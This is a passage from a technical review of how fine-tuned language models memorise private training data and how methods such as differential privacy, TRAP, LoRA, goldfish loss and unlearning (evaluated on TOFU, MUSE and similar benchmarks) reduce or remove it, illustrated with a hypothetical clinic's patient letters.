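The penalty reduced memorisation at higher strengths, though with a drawback, but tuning it in the usual way would have made it look ineffective. Even with the strongest penalty, the model still memorised 47 canaries when each appeared in 256 examples. The penalty didn't help when Downey and colleagues fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a small pretrained model. They suggest this is because it pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their pretrained values.

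They also tried software that replaces names, dates and numbers with placeholders. It protected the target words of only two canaries, because they had written the canaries to be sensitive without such details. One canary described a public figure hiding a lost pregnancy. In the clinic's letters, similar software would probably catch Feld's patient number but miss a compromising remark written in ordinary words.

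The method that worked best was differential privacy. At each training step, the program limits how much any single example can change the weights, then adds random noise to the combined change. This gives a formal guarantee. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one example, then for any set S of possible models,

Pr(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

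A small ε means that nobody can tell much from the model about whether the example was in the data, while a large ε allows the example to have a large effect on the model. The constant δ is a small allowance for failure. Downey and colleagues found that DistilGPT2 completed all 50 canaries without differential privacy and none with it at ε = 8, even with 256 examples per canary. Held-out loss rose from 3.50 to 3.78 nats, which raises perplexity by about a third.

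The guarantee alone doesn't explain this success, because at ε = 8 the factor e^ε is nearly 3,000, and the guarantee covers one example, not 256 copies of the same secret. In practice the noise seems to protect much better than the guarantee implies. But this result comes from a single privacy setting, so it doesn't show whether a weaker setting would have stopped the memorisation with smaller drawbacks.

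### Comparing the model with one trained on the other half

Differential privacy restrains the model on every example, including what the examples have in common. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues look for a way to restrain only what the model learns from individual records. They divide the fine-tuning data at random into two halves and train a model on each, starting from the same base model and using the same recipe. For each token in the first half they compute the Target Reference Advantage (TRA):

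TRA = log p(token | text before it; target model) − log p(token | text before it; reference model)

The target model is trained on the half that contains the token, and the reference model is trained on the other half. A TRA near zero means the target predicts the token about as well as the reference, which learned the same task from other records. A high value means something in the target's half made the token easier to predict, and a negative value means the reference predicts it better.

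Both of the clinic's models would give "sincerely" a probability of about 0.99 after "Yours", so its TRA is about zero. For a digit of Feld's patient number, the target model might give a probability of 0.98 and the reference model 0.1, which is the chance of guessing one of ten digits at random. The TRA of that digit would then be log(0.98/0.1), or about 2.3 nats.

TRA is related to counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with and without a text. When each model trains on half of the data, TRA averaged over many random splits equals the counterfactual effect on the log-probability. TRA needs two models instead of hundreds, but a single pair gives a noisy estimate.

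The reference model has not seen the target's half, so its loss there is a held-out loss. Since both models follow the same recipe, the expected average TRA over all the trained tokens equals the target's held-out loss minus its training loss. Developers already watch this gap for signs of overfitting, and TRA breaks it down by token.

### The penalty

Because TRA changes smoothly with the target's weights, training can reduce it directly. The Target Reference Advantage Penalty (TRAP) adds a term to the ordinary loss:

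loss = average over trained tokens of [ −log p(token) + w × max(0, TRA − ε) ]

Here w is the weight of the penalty and ε is a threshold, unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. In the main version, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues train the reference first in the normal way and then freeze it. A token with a TRA below the threshold adds nothing to the penalty, so the model learns it as usual. Above the threshold, the penalty multiplies the token's contribution to the gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) by 1 − w:

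- With w = 0.5, the model goes on learning the token at half strength.
- With w = 1, the token has no further effect.
- With w = 2, the contribution reverses, and training pushes the token's probability back down.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and w is 2. The target can learn "Yours sincerely" until it predicts the phrase as well as the reference does. The first digit of Feld's number starts at a probability of about 0.1 in both models, and as soon as the target's probability rises above that, the penalty pushes it back down. The clinic doesn't have to label the number as sensitive, because the reference model's failure to predict it triggers the penalty.

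Limiting each token also limits the whole secret. If every token in a span of L tokens stays at or below the threshold ε, the target gives the span at most e^(Lε) times the reference's probability. For an eight-digit number and a threshold of 0.05, that factor is about 1.5. But the penalty only discourages the model from crossing the threshold, so the clinic would have to check afterwards that no token had crossed it.

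The penalty limits memorisation of a text only if the reference hasn't memorised it too. If letters about Feld are in both halves, the reference may also have memorised her number, and then the penalty will never act on it. The clinic would therefore again have to divide the data by patient. The clinic also can't save effort by using the base model as the reference. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did this, the penalty fell on everything the task teaches, so the model got worse at the task while memorising nearly as much as before.

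### Three sets of data and four scores

They tested the penalty on three kinds of records:

- **Essays.** These are about 6,500 real student essays in which realistic substitutes had replaced the original names, email addresses and other personal details. The model learns to predict every token, including these details.
- **Job applications.** A language model wrote messy files about invented applicants. The model being tested learns to pick out an applicant's email address, phone number and postal address, then has to produce them without the file.
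- **Clinical cases.** These are the case reports mentioned earlier. The model has to recall each diagnosis from the invented patient identifier alone.

For each secret, they computed four scores: its probability per token, the same probability standardised as in Min-K++, its exposure among up to 63 other real values of the same type, and its TRA. They used each score as a membership test and again summarised the test's performance as 2 × |AUC − 0.5|, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. The worst-case score is the highest of the four results.

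The absolute value matters especially for the TRAP penalty, because its strongest settings made training secrets less probable than secrets the model had never been trained on. That difference also reveals which secrets were in the training data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues take this as evidence that the penalty is too strong and suggest a smaller w or a higher threshold.

Using several scores guards against the weaknesses of each. The standardised score, for instance, becomes unreliable when a model is almost certain of a token. In one 1.4-billion-parameter model, this score ranked 23.4% of the held-out diagnoses above the typical memorised one, while plain probability ranked only 1.1% above it.

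A worst-case score of exactly zero is an unrealistic target, because chance alone can raise a single score to about 0.26 in the main comparison on clinical cases, which used only 20 secrets. For the essays, chance can raise it to about 0.17.

### What makes a model memorise more

Before testing any defence, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues changed one feature of ordinary fine-tuning at a time. They attribute most of the results to a model first learning what the examples have in common and then, if training continues, what is specific to each one.

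Memorisation kept rising when training continued past the minimum validation loss, and levelled off only after roughly ten times as many passes through the data. In 35 matched pairs of runs on job applications, the version with the lowest validation loss gave secrets from its training data 2.6 times the probability of unseen ones. After further training, the ratio was 112.

The model memorised more of each example when the dataset was smaller. Among the runs that continued past the lowest validation loss, the same ratio was about 5,500 with 20 applicants and 2.7 with 2,198. The small datasets mostly did not need more passes than the large ones to reach that loss, so extra repetition doesn't explain the difference.

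Higher learning rates led to more memorisation in 14 of 15 series of experiments, even between models with the same training loss. The difference was much smaller when measured with TRA, because a high learning rate also makes the reference model more confident. The experiments did not explain the rest of the effect.

**Hard tasks.** In one experiment, models had to calculate an applicant's "portal number" from details in the applicant's file, using a rule they weren't told. When the rule was a simple lookup table, the models learned it and memorised almost nothing. They never learned the four harder rules, so they could lower the loss only by memorising each applicant's number. For one of these rules, the larger models could eventually recite 15–20% of the training applicants' numbers without seeing the file.

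**Rare subgroups.** The clearest warning for the clinic comes from a test with 20 unusual examples hidden among 2,000. Each of the 20 asked for the applicant's favourite number, and the answer was a random four-digit number that was not in the file. When the models trained on these 20 examples alone, validation loss stopped improving after one pass, because there was nothing general to learn. In the larger set, the ordinary examples kept validation loss falling for about ten passes, and the models memorised a little more of the 20 numbers on each pass. The probability of those numbers, relative to the reference model, was roughly 15 to 66 times higher than when the models trained on the 20 examples alone. These ratios varied widely between runs, so they are only a rough guide.

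Memorisation was not visible in the validation curve. The 160-million-parameter model had memorised the 20 secrets almost perfectly, but its held-out loss was only 0.012 nats.

A patient number in a discharge letter is similar if the model can't copy it from the notes, because it is a few unpredictable digits in otherwise predictable text. The essays contain many such details, and their memorisation rose from the start of training, rather than only after validation loss reached its lowest point. The danger may be smaller for large models. In a related experiment that hid clinical cases among job applications, the effect disappeared at one billion and eight billion parameters because those models learned the main task in one or two passes.

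Model size had no consistent effect on memorisation when training stopped at the lowest validation loss. In one comparison, larger essay models appeared to memorise less, but only because they had been trained at a lower learning rate.

### The methods compared

Early stopping, which keeps the version of the model with the lowest validation loss, is the simplest method. The 35 matched pairs show that it prevents much of the memorisation, but it can't prevent all of it, and it works worst on rare secrets. Slack and Al Moubayed's results suggest that task performance may be a better stopping criterion than validation loss.

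Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore applied early stopping to every model in their main comparison, so that the other methods had to improve on it. Among those methods were:

- **LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Instead of changing all 4.2 million numbers in a matrix of 2,048 rows and columns, it trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to the original. At rank 4 these contain 16,384 numbers, which leaves less room to store individual records.
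- **Goldfish loss** leaves some tokens out of the loss, so the model is never trained to predict them.
- **Dropout** randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Like weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, it is a standard remedy for overfitting.

The table gives two points from each method's curve, the one with the lowest held-out loss and the one with the least memorisation. Each cell shows the held-out loss in nats, followed by the worst-case score. The essay model had 70 million parameters and the clinical model had one billion.

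| Method | Essays, lowest loss | Essays, least memorisation | Clinical cases, lowest loss | Clinical cases, least memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 3.42 / 0.42 | 3.55 / 0.12 | 2.14 / 0.76 | 2.92 / 0.24 |
| LoRA | 3.36 / 0.21 | 3.42 / 0.19 | 3.11 / 0.24 | 4.33 / 0.10 |
| TRAP with LoRA | 3.36 / 0.23 | 3.52 / 0.13 | – | – |
| Differential privacy | 3.73 / 0.17 | 3.85 / 0.16 | 3.93 / 0.18 | 4.57 / 0.09 |
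| Goldfish loss | 3.50 / 0.67 | 3.59 / 0.52 | 2.28 / 0.79 | 2.38 / 0.68 |
| Dropout | 3.48 / 0.62 | – | 2.07 / 0.84 | 2.22 / 0.84 |

Without any of these methods, fine-tuning lowered the essay model's loss from 3.91 to about 3.5, with a worst-case score of 0.71, and the clinical model had a loss of 2.28. Differential privacy removed more than half of the essay model's improvement in loss. Dropout and most other ordinary regularisers gave results close to the unprotected model's at every usable setting. They act on features such as large weights or confident predictions, which can also result from learning a real pattern well.

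On the clinical cases, TRAP gives the best trade-off between memorisation and loss at mid-range scores. With w = 2, it reached a worst-case score of 0.38 at a loss of 2.64, and no other type of method came close to that score at a similar loss. Its lead is smaller at low scores, where TRAP reached 0.24 at a loss of 2.92 and LoRA reached the same score at a loss of 3.11. A score of 0.24 is within the range of chance for 20 secrets.

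LoRA prevents memorisation better than the headline result suggests. On the essays, it beat TRAP alone over most of the range. In the experiment with 20 favourite numbers, rank-1 LoRA had a worst-case score of 0.17 and a lower held-out loss than the unprotected model. Rank-64 LoRA with the penalty scored 0.14 and had a slightly lower loss than rank-1 LoRA, but with so few secrets the two scores are too close to rank. A clinic that wants a first defence without training a reference model could reasonably start with low-rank LoRA, then test whether the model still learns the task well enough.

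A single result can be misleading, as the one-billion-parameter essay model shows. Raising its weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 appeared to cut the worst-case score from 0.63 to 0.37 without hurting performance, but the improvement may have come from stopping training one pass earlier. The validation losses after the first and second passes were nearly tied, and the choice between those two versions alone changed the leakage by about a factor of two.

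### Goldfish loss and long copies

Goldfish loss looks poor in this comparison partly because its inventors had a different aim. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, wanted to stop models from reproducing long passages word for word. Their loss is

goldfish loss = −(1 / number of tokens kept) × Σ log p(token | text before it), summed over the tokens kept

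The goldfish loss leaves about one token in k out of the training loss. The choice of token depends only on the 13 tokens before it, so the same tokens are left out wherever a passage occurs. If the choice changed on every pass, the model would eventually learn the whole passage.

When the model generates the passage, it has to guess each dropped token. Suppose it gives memorised tokens a probability of 0.999 and dropped ones 0.95. With one token in three dropped, the chance of sampling 256 tokens exactly falls from 77% to about 1%. For 16 tokens, it falls only from 98% to 75%.

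In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 100 passes on 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 of them with the normal loss and none with goldfish loss at k = 4. Because goldfish loss drops some tokens, a model trained with it needs more data to match normal training on general text. At k = 4, it needs 26.7 billion tokens instead of 20 billion.

Goldfish loss still leaves clear traces of which documents were in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a test based on zlib identified well over 60% of the training documents at every setting. Goldfish loss is also a weak defence for short secrets, so it suits a publisher worried about whole pages better than a clinic worried about a number. If each digit of Feld's number has a one-in-four chance of being dropped, there is a 10% chance that the model trains on all eight. On average it misses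 two, which leaves an attacker 100 possibilities to try.

### Regularisers and n-gram scores

A method that works on one kind of memorised text may fail on another. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) introduces TinyMem, a set of small models that train quickly on data with known planted sequences. In one test, the models learned number sequences, some of which contained random errors. A normal model memorised 34.7% of the faulty sequences. Spectral norm regularisation, which penalises high sensitivity to small changes in the input, cut this to 0.05% and hardly affected accuracy.

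The same method left 99.8% of the planted sequences intact when they consisted of a trigger followed by a repeated number. It also did not reduce memorisation of random errors in Wikipedia text. Another method, example-tied dropout, gives each training example some weights of its own and deletes those weights after training. It removed nearly all the memorisation, but accuracy on the number sequences fell from 97% to 42% or less.

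Developers can also stop fine-tuning when partial copying increases. Slack and Al Moubayed proposed stopping when a score based on matching n-grams rises, because this happens before the model begins to copy long passages exactly. They also turned the idea into a penalty that can be applied throughout training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested an n-gram penalty of their own design, which reached a worst-case score of 0.64 on the clinical cases at a loss of 2.45, well behind TRAP. This does not directly test Slack and Al Moubayed's method, and a penalty on repeated word sequences is unlikely to do much to stop a model from linking an identifier to a diagnosis.

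### What TRAP leaves unsettled

TRAP's biggest practical drawback is that the released model is trained on only half the data, because the other half goes to the reference model. More data also reduces memorisation, so TRAP should be compared with a simpler method trained on everything. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that TRAP still does better, but their detailed results for the small essay model don't support this. LoRA trained on both halves had a lower loss (3.33 against 3.37) and a lower worst-case score (0.14 against 0.17) than TRAP with LoRA trained on one half. The scores are not fully comparable, since TRA can't properly test a model that has trained on both halves, but there is little reason to give up half the data on these essays.

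TRAP also has no formal guarantee like that of differential privacy. The tests cover an attacker who applies fixed scores to the finished model. An attacker could instead train imitation models with and without a given record, using the same defence, and learn what difference the record makes. Nobody has tested TRAP against this attack. Held-out loss is also an indirect measure of usefulness, and the experiments don't establish that the protected clinical models still give good diagnoses.

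### Blocking the output and leaving the weights alone

If a model has already memorised a text, its developer can reduce copying by changing how the model generates output. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs* (Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi, 2025) describes TokenSwap, which runs a small language model beside the large one. For common grammatical words such as "the" and "in", TokenSwap replaces the large model's probabilities with the small model's, rescaled so that the total probability of these words stays the same. The probabilities of all other tokens are unchanged. Small models memorise little, so the output is likely to depart from a long memorised passage at one of the common words.

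Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B for 50 passes on 2,000 stories and, separately, on 2,000 mathematical abstracts. TokenSwap reduced the rate of exact copying from 83.4% to 0.1% for the stories and from 93.6% to 1.8% for the abstracts. But it would not protect Feld's patient number, because digits are not grammatical words. If a user types "Marta Feld, patient number", every correct digit keeps the probability that the large model gives it.

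El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, insert a new layer just before the step that turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, and train only that layer. During training the layer adds noise, and an extra term in the loss penalises it for passing on too much information. The idea is that exact copying depends on finer detail than ordinary writing does, so restricting this information should remove copying first.

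To check that the bottleneck itself matters, they also trained an ordinary layer in the same position. They then applied Cooper and colleagues' sliding-window test to several books, again with a threshold of 0.1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers of extracted windows were:

| Book | Original model | With an ordinary layer | With the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
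| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 | 974 | 351 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |

The ordinary layer accounts for much of the reduction, but the bottleneck produces a larger one on every book. The benefit ranges from a 97% reduction for *The Fellowship of the Ring* to 33% for *Crime and Punishment*.

El Zein and colleagues did not run the same test on comparable books that the model had never processed. They trained the new layers on reasoning exercises, which may have made all literary prose less probable, memorised or not.

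The bottleneck's effect on benchmark scores depends on the model. Qwen3 8B scored almost the same with the bottleneck as without it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (49.5% against 49.7%), and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions (90.3% against 90.6%). Llama fell from 64.0% to 59.8% on MMLU but rose from 15.5% to 25.2% on IFEval. The ordinary layer produced the same rise, so it can't be attributed to the bottleneck. Both models took 9–10% longer to generate each token. Neither benchmark tests whether the model can still write good fiction, the ability that a filter on literary text seems most likely to harm.

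El Zein and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments show the text is harder to extract, not that it has been removed from the weights. Anyone who has the model file can remove the added layer. A clinic that offers access to its model only through a web service might accept that risk, but the method would not satisfy a request to delete Feld's data from the model.

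## How is forgetting weighed against what the model should keep?

To remove Marta Feld's data from the model itself, the clinic has to change the weights, and the same weights produce every other patient's letter. Most methods of selective forgetting therefore minimise a sum of two losses, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write as

total loss = forget loss (on the forget set) + λ × retain loss (on the retain set)

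The forget loss falls as the model loses Feld's letter, and the retain loss rises as the model gets worse at the letters it should keep. The constant λ sets how much that damage counts. At λ = 0 nothing protects the other letters, and at a very large λ the model hardly changes. No value removes the conflict, because most of Feld's letter consists of phrases that the other letters need too. (Some methods apply the forget loss only to the sensitive words for this reason.)

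### The forget loss

Methods differ mainly in how they define the forget loss. Gradient ascent, the reversed training step mentioned earlier, raises the ordinary loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit. Lowering a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss as much as lowering it from 1 to 0.01, so the method keeps lowering probabilities long after the model has stopped producing the text. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

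Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade. For each unwanted text it minimises

(2/β) × log[1 + (p / p₀)^β]

where p is the probability that the model now gives to the text, p₀ is the probability before treatment, and β is a constant. The push starts out as strong as in gradient ascent and weakens as p falls. Take β = 0.1 and a 50-token passage. By the time the probability of every token has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, the push is down to a tenth of its original strength. This makes NPO more stable but also weaker, and in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) gradient ascent removed the targeted data more thoroughly. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with p₀ and uses the average log-probability per token.

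Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. Training steers one layer's activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random direction, while the retain loss keeps activations on other text close to their original values. Refusal training is simpler and teaches the model to answer questions about the forget set with something like "I don't know".

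Choosing λ well does not guarantee a good balance throughout training. Many retain losses measure how far the model has moved from its original predictions. At the start it has not moved at all, so the retain loss has no effect and the first steps follow the forget loss alone. *Unlearning That Lasts* derives how hard those steps push when the aim is to teach a refusal. If q is the probability that the model currently gives to the refusal token, the size of the gradient is

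- 2(1 − q) for the ordinary loss,
- q(1 − q) × log[(1 + q)/q] for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between two distributions.

At q = 0.001 these come to 1.998 and 0.007. The ordinary loss is therefore strongest when the retain loss does not counteract it. The paper's own method, JensUn, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for both losses, so the forget loss strengthens only as the retain loss does.

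### TOFU

The invented authors in the earlier ROUGE-L example come from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). A model has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the 200 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the questions. Because the authors do not exist, the model can only have learned about them during fine-tuning, so a retain-only model is easy to make.

The main score on the forget set is the truth ratio. For each question, a language model writes a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same style. The paraphrase is necessary because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact training wording. With each probability P raised to the power 1/length, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage,

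truth ratio = average P(wrong answer) / P(paraphrased right answer)

A value near 0 means the model strongly prefers the truth, and a value near 1 means it has no preference. Suppose the model gives "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" a probability of 0.5 per token and the wrong versions, such as one that ends in "Romance", an average of 0.3. The ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If a forgetting method makes all of these answers a tenth as probable per token, the ratio is still 0.6, so it shows that the model still prefers the truth, which the drop in raw probability would obscure. Dorna and colleagues use a different version, right / (right + wrong), in which a high value means the model still has the knowledge.

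Even a retain-only model won't score exactly 1, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Maini and colleagues therefore compute the truth ratio of every forget-set question on both the treated model and the retain-only model, and compare the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each value v, the test computes the share of each model's truth ratios that are at or below v. Its statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares. **Forget quality** is the resulting p-value. A high p-value means that the test detects no clear difference between the two models' truth ratios, and a p-value below 0.05 counts as failure. For a model fine-tuned on everything that had forgotten nothing, the p-value on the 10% forget set was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

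A p-value depends on both the number of questions and the size of the difference. If D is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.4 for the 40 questions of the smallest forget set and about 0.0000002 for the 400 questions of the largest, so the same gap between the models would pass in the first case and fail badly in the second. The test also doesn't account for which ratio belongs to which question. A model that retains information about one author and has forgotten another too thoroughly could match the overall distribution, so a clinic with a single patient to remove would need to examine the questions about that patient separately.

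**Model utility** measures how well the model retains what it should keep. It combines three scores (the probability of the right answer, ROUGE-L recall and a rescaled truth ratio) on each of three sets of questions (about the retained invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world). Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the nine scores, which is 9 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. This mean drops sharply if even one score is very low. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.31, while the ordinary average is 0.81.

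None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried did well. On the 1% forget set, forget quality never reached 0.05, even after ten passes. On the larger sets, some models reached high forget quality, but by then they were unusable, and one answer about an invented author ended in "running running running". When GradDiff removed 5% of the authors from Llama 2 7B, ROUGE scores fell fastest on the other invented authors, more slowly on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. A clinic that checked only general knowledge after removing Feld's letters would therefore be testing the knowledge least likely to be damaged.

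Later methods improved quickly. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% set a few months later, although that set, with 40 questions, is the easiest to pass.

### MUSE

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, test whole documents instead of short answers. One of their two collections consists of BBC news articles published after August 2023, too late for the base model, Llama 2 7B, to have learned them earlier. The other consists of the *Harry Potter* books, with articles from a fan wiki as the retain set. They report three scores for the forget set, which correspond closely to the three things that Feld might be asking for:

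- **Verbatim memorisation** is the average ROUGE-L between the model's continuation of a passage and the true continuation.
- **Knowledge memorisation** is the average ROUGE-L between the model's answers to questions about the text and the right answers, most of which are short.
- **Privacy leakage** compares how well a Min-K membership test separates the forget set from unseen articles on the treated model and on the retain-only model.

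The formula for the last is

privacy leakage = (AUC of treated model − AUC of retain-only model) / AUC of retain-only model

Lee and colleagues count the AUC in the opposite direction from the membership tests described earlier. Here 0 means that forget-set articles always look more like training data than unseen ones do, and 1 means that they always look less like it. A large negative result is therefore a sign of too little forgetting and a large positive one a sign of too much. They measure utility as knowledge memorisation on the retain set, where high is good. These are some of the results for news, all multiplied by 100:

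| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before forgetting | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retain-only | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty for changed predictions | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

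The NPO results show why copying and knowledge need separate scores. After NPO, the model could hardly continue any article in its original words, but it still answered questions about the articles far better than the retain-only model. Scores for forgetting also mean little without a utility score. Gradient ascent came close to a perfect privacy score but destroyed the model. Presumably a ruined model predicts all news equally badly, so a membership test can't tell which articles it was trained on.

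Utility fell further when Lee and colleagues enlarged the forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. It also tended to fall with each new request when they removed four batches of articles one after another. If patients wrote in one by one, the clinic would also have to make successive removals, and it should repeat its utility tests after each one instead of relying on the first result. *LUME*, another benchmark, also finds that current methods do not remove sensitive information effectively without a significant loss of utility.

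### Eight methods and three scores

Dorna and colleagues ran the widest comparison, in which Llama 3.2 1B had to forget 20 of TOFU's authors. They gave each of eight methods 27 tuning runs and then combined ten measurements into three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Memorisation** is the harmonic mean of four numbers, each 1 minus a measure of what the model still has: extraction strength, token accuracy, the probability of a paraphrased answer, and the truth ratio. Despite the name, a high score means that the model has forgotten more.
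- **Privacy** is the harmonic mean of four scores for how closely the model matches the retain-only model on the LOSS, zlib, Min-K and Min-K++ tests.
- **Utility** is the harmonic mean of TOFU's model utility and a fluency score from a classifier that detects gibberish, both relative to the model before forgetting.

Besides the methods already described, they tested two forms of refusal training (IdkNLL and IdkDPO), AltPO and UNDIAL. AltPO teaches the model plausible false answers, and UNDIAL trains it on its own predictions after lowering the unwanted token's logit. The last column is their overall score. The arithmetic mean is added for comparison.

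| Model | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before forgetting | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Retain-only | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
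| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.009 |

By arithmetic mean, GradDiff beats RMU and comes second of the eight. By harmonic mean it comes last by a wide margin:

GradDiff: 3 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.003 + 1/0.79) = 0.009

RMU: 3 / (1/0.47 + 1/0.50 + 1/0.61) = 0.52

The term 1/0.003 is about 333, far larger than the other two. Unlike an arithmetic mean, a harmonic mean doesn't let excellent forgetting make up for a complete failure of privacy. It is the better choice if the clinic needs all three, but it is too sensitive to tiny differences near zero. Raising GradDiff's privacy score from 0.003 to 0.006 would double its total, although either value is a failure. The clinic could avoid this problem by setting a minimum for each score in advance. It could then reject GradDiff without deciding how many points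 of utility a point of privacy is worth.

Leaving out privacy reverses the ranking. On memorisation and utility alone, GradDiff comes first with 0.87 and SimNPO drops to sixth with 0.49. The retain-only model, which never had the data, would get 0.47 by the same formula. The published table lists it at 0.58, apparently carried over from the three-part score. At 0.47 it would rank below six of the eight methods, which suggests that the scoring rewards the wrong thing.

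### Forgetting too much

The retain-only model has a memorisation score of only 0.31 because any model that can write plausible answers about an author will get some of the words right. The proper target is therefore 0.31, although Dorna and colleagues treat 1 as the best possible score. SimNPO scores almost exactly 0.31 and UNDIAL slightly less. GradDiff scores 0.97, which is 0.66 above the target, so its score reflects damage to the model as much as successful forgetting.

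Overshooting also leaves the kind of trace described earlier, because the treated model predicts the deleted text less well than text it was never trained on. In Lee and colleagues' news results, the retain-only model had an AUC of 0.47, so GradDiff's privacy leakage of 108.1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. Gradient ascent with the penalty for changed predictions forgot too little and had an AUC of about 0.02. In either case, an attacker who knew which way to guess could pick the forget-set article out of a random pair 98% of the time.

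In Dorna and colleagues' comparison, the model had a privacy score of 0.10 before any forgetting and 0.06 after AltPO, NPO or IdkDPO. By this measure, each method left the model further from the retain-only model than it was before.

Dorna and colleagues conclude that developers should stop applying a forgetting method as soon as the model's behaviour has returned to its default. But a developer who has a retain-only model to compare against could simply release that model. For a single request, the clinic may well do better to repeat the fine-tuning without Feld's letters. Forgetting methods become attractive only when requests are too frequent for that. The clinic could then use held-out letters in place of the retain-only model, and stop when Feld's letters are about as hard for the model to predict as the held-out ones.

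A refusal can also reveal that Feld's data was deleted, if the model answers "No idea" about her but makes up a number for a name that was not in its training data. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) point out that matching a retrained model may mean producing false statements, while a stock refusal does not match it and may leak information about what was deleted. *Unlearning That Lasts* favours refusals because invented answers are undesirable in practice. That is reasonable for a model that answers patients' questions, but it conflicts with the aim of leaving no trace unless the clinic also trains the model to refuse for people who were not in its training data.

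### What the model still does well

Many studies measure utility with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They usually score it by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without having it generate text, so a model can score well even if it can no longer write a sentence. Fan and colleagues raise the same objection and find that MMLU does not fully reveal the over-forgetting that NPO and similar methods cause.

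*Unlearning That Lasts* adds two checks on free text, both based on replies to a standard set of general instructions. The **repetition score** is a weighted average of the entropy of word pairs and word triples. A reply that consists of one word over and over contains a single distinct pair, so its entropy is 0, and varied prose scores high. Random words would score high too, which is why a second check is necessary. For the **win rate**, a language model grades the replies of the original and the treated model from 1 to 10:

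win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

A treated model that writes as well as the original should score about 0.5. The experiment tried to remove 100 little-known historical facts from Llama 3.2 3B, including some about the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. The forget column gives the percentage of these facts that the model still produced in reply to at least one of several wordings of the prompt.

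| Method | Forget questions answered (%) | MMLU (%) | Repetition score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 59.6 | 637 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 23.4 | 0 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 2 | 57.5 | 442 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6 | 57.6 | 447 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 32 | 57.7 | 101 | 0.10 |
| RMU | 12 | 49.6 | 618 | 0.37 |
| Refusal training, ordinary loss | 1 | 58.1 | 600 | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0 | 57.7 | 625 | 0.48 |

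SimNPO lost less than two points on MMLU, but its replies were highly repetitive and the judge seldom preferred them. RMU scored much lower than GradDiff on MMLU but produced considerably better replies, so ranking the two by MMLU alone would put them in the wrong order for anyone who needs a model that writes. JensUn and refusal training with the ordinary loss forgot almost equally well, but only JensUn kept its win rate, which fits the calculation about the first training steps.

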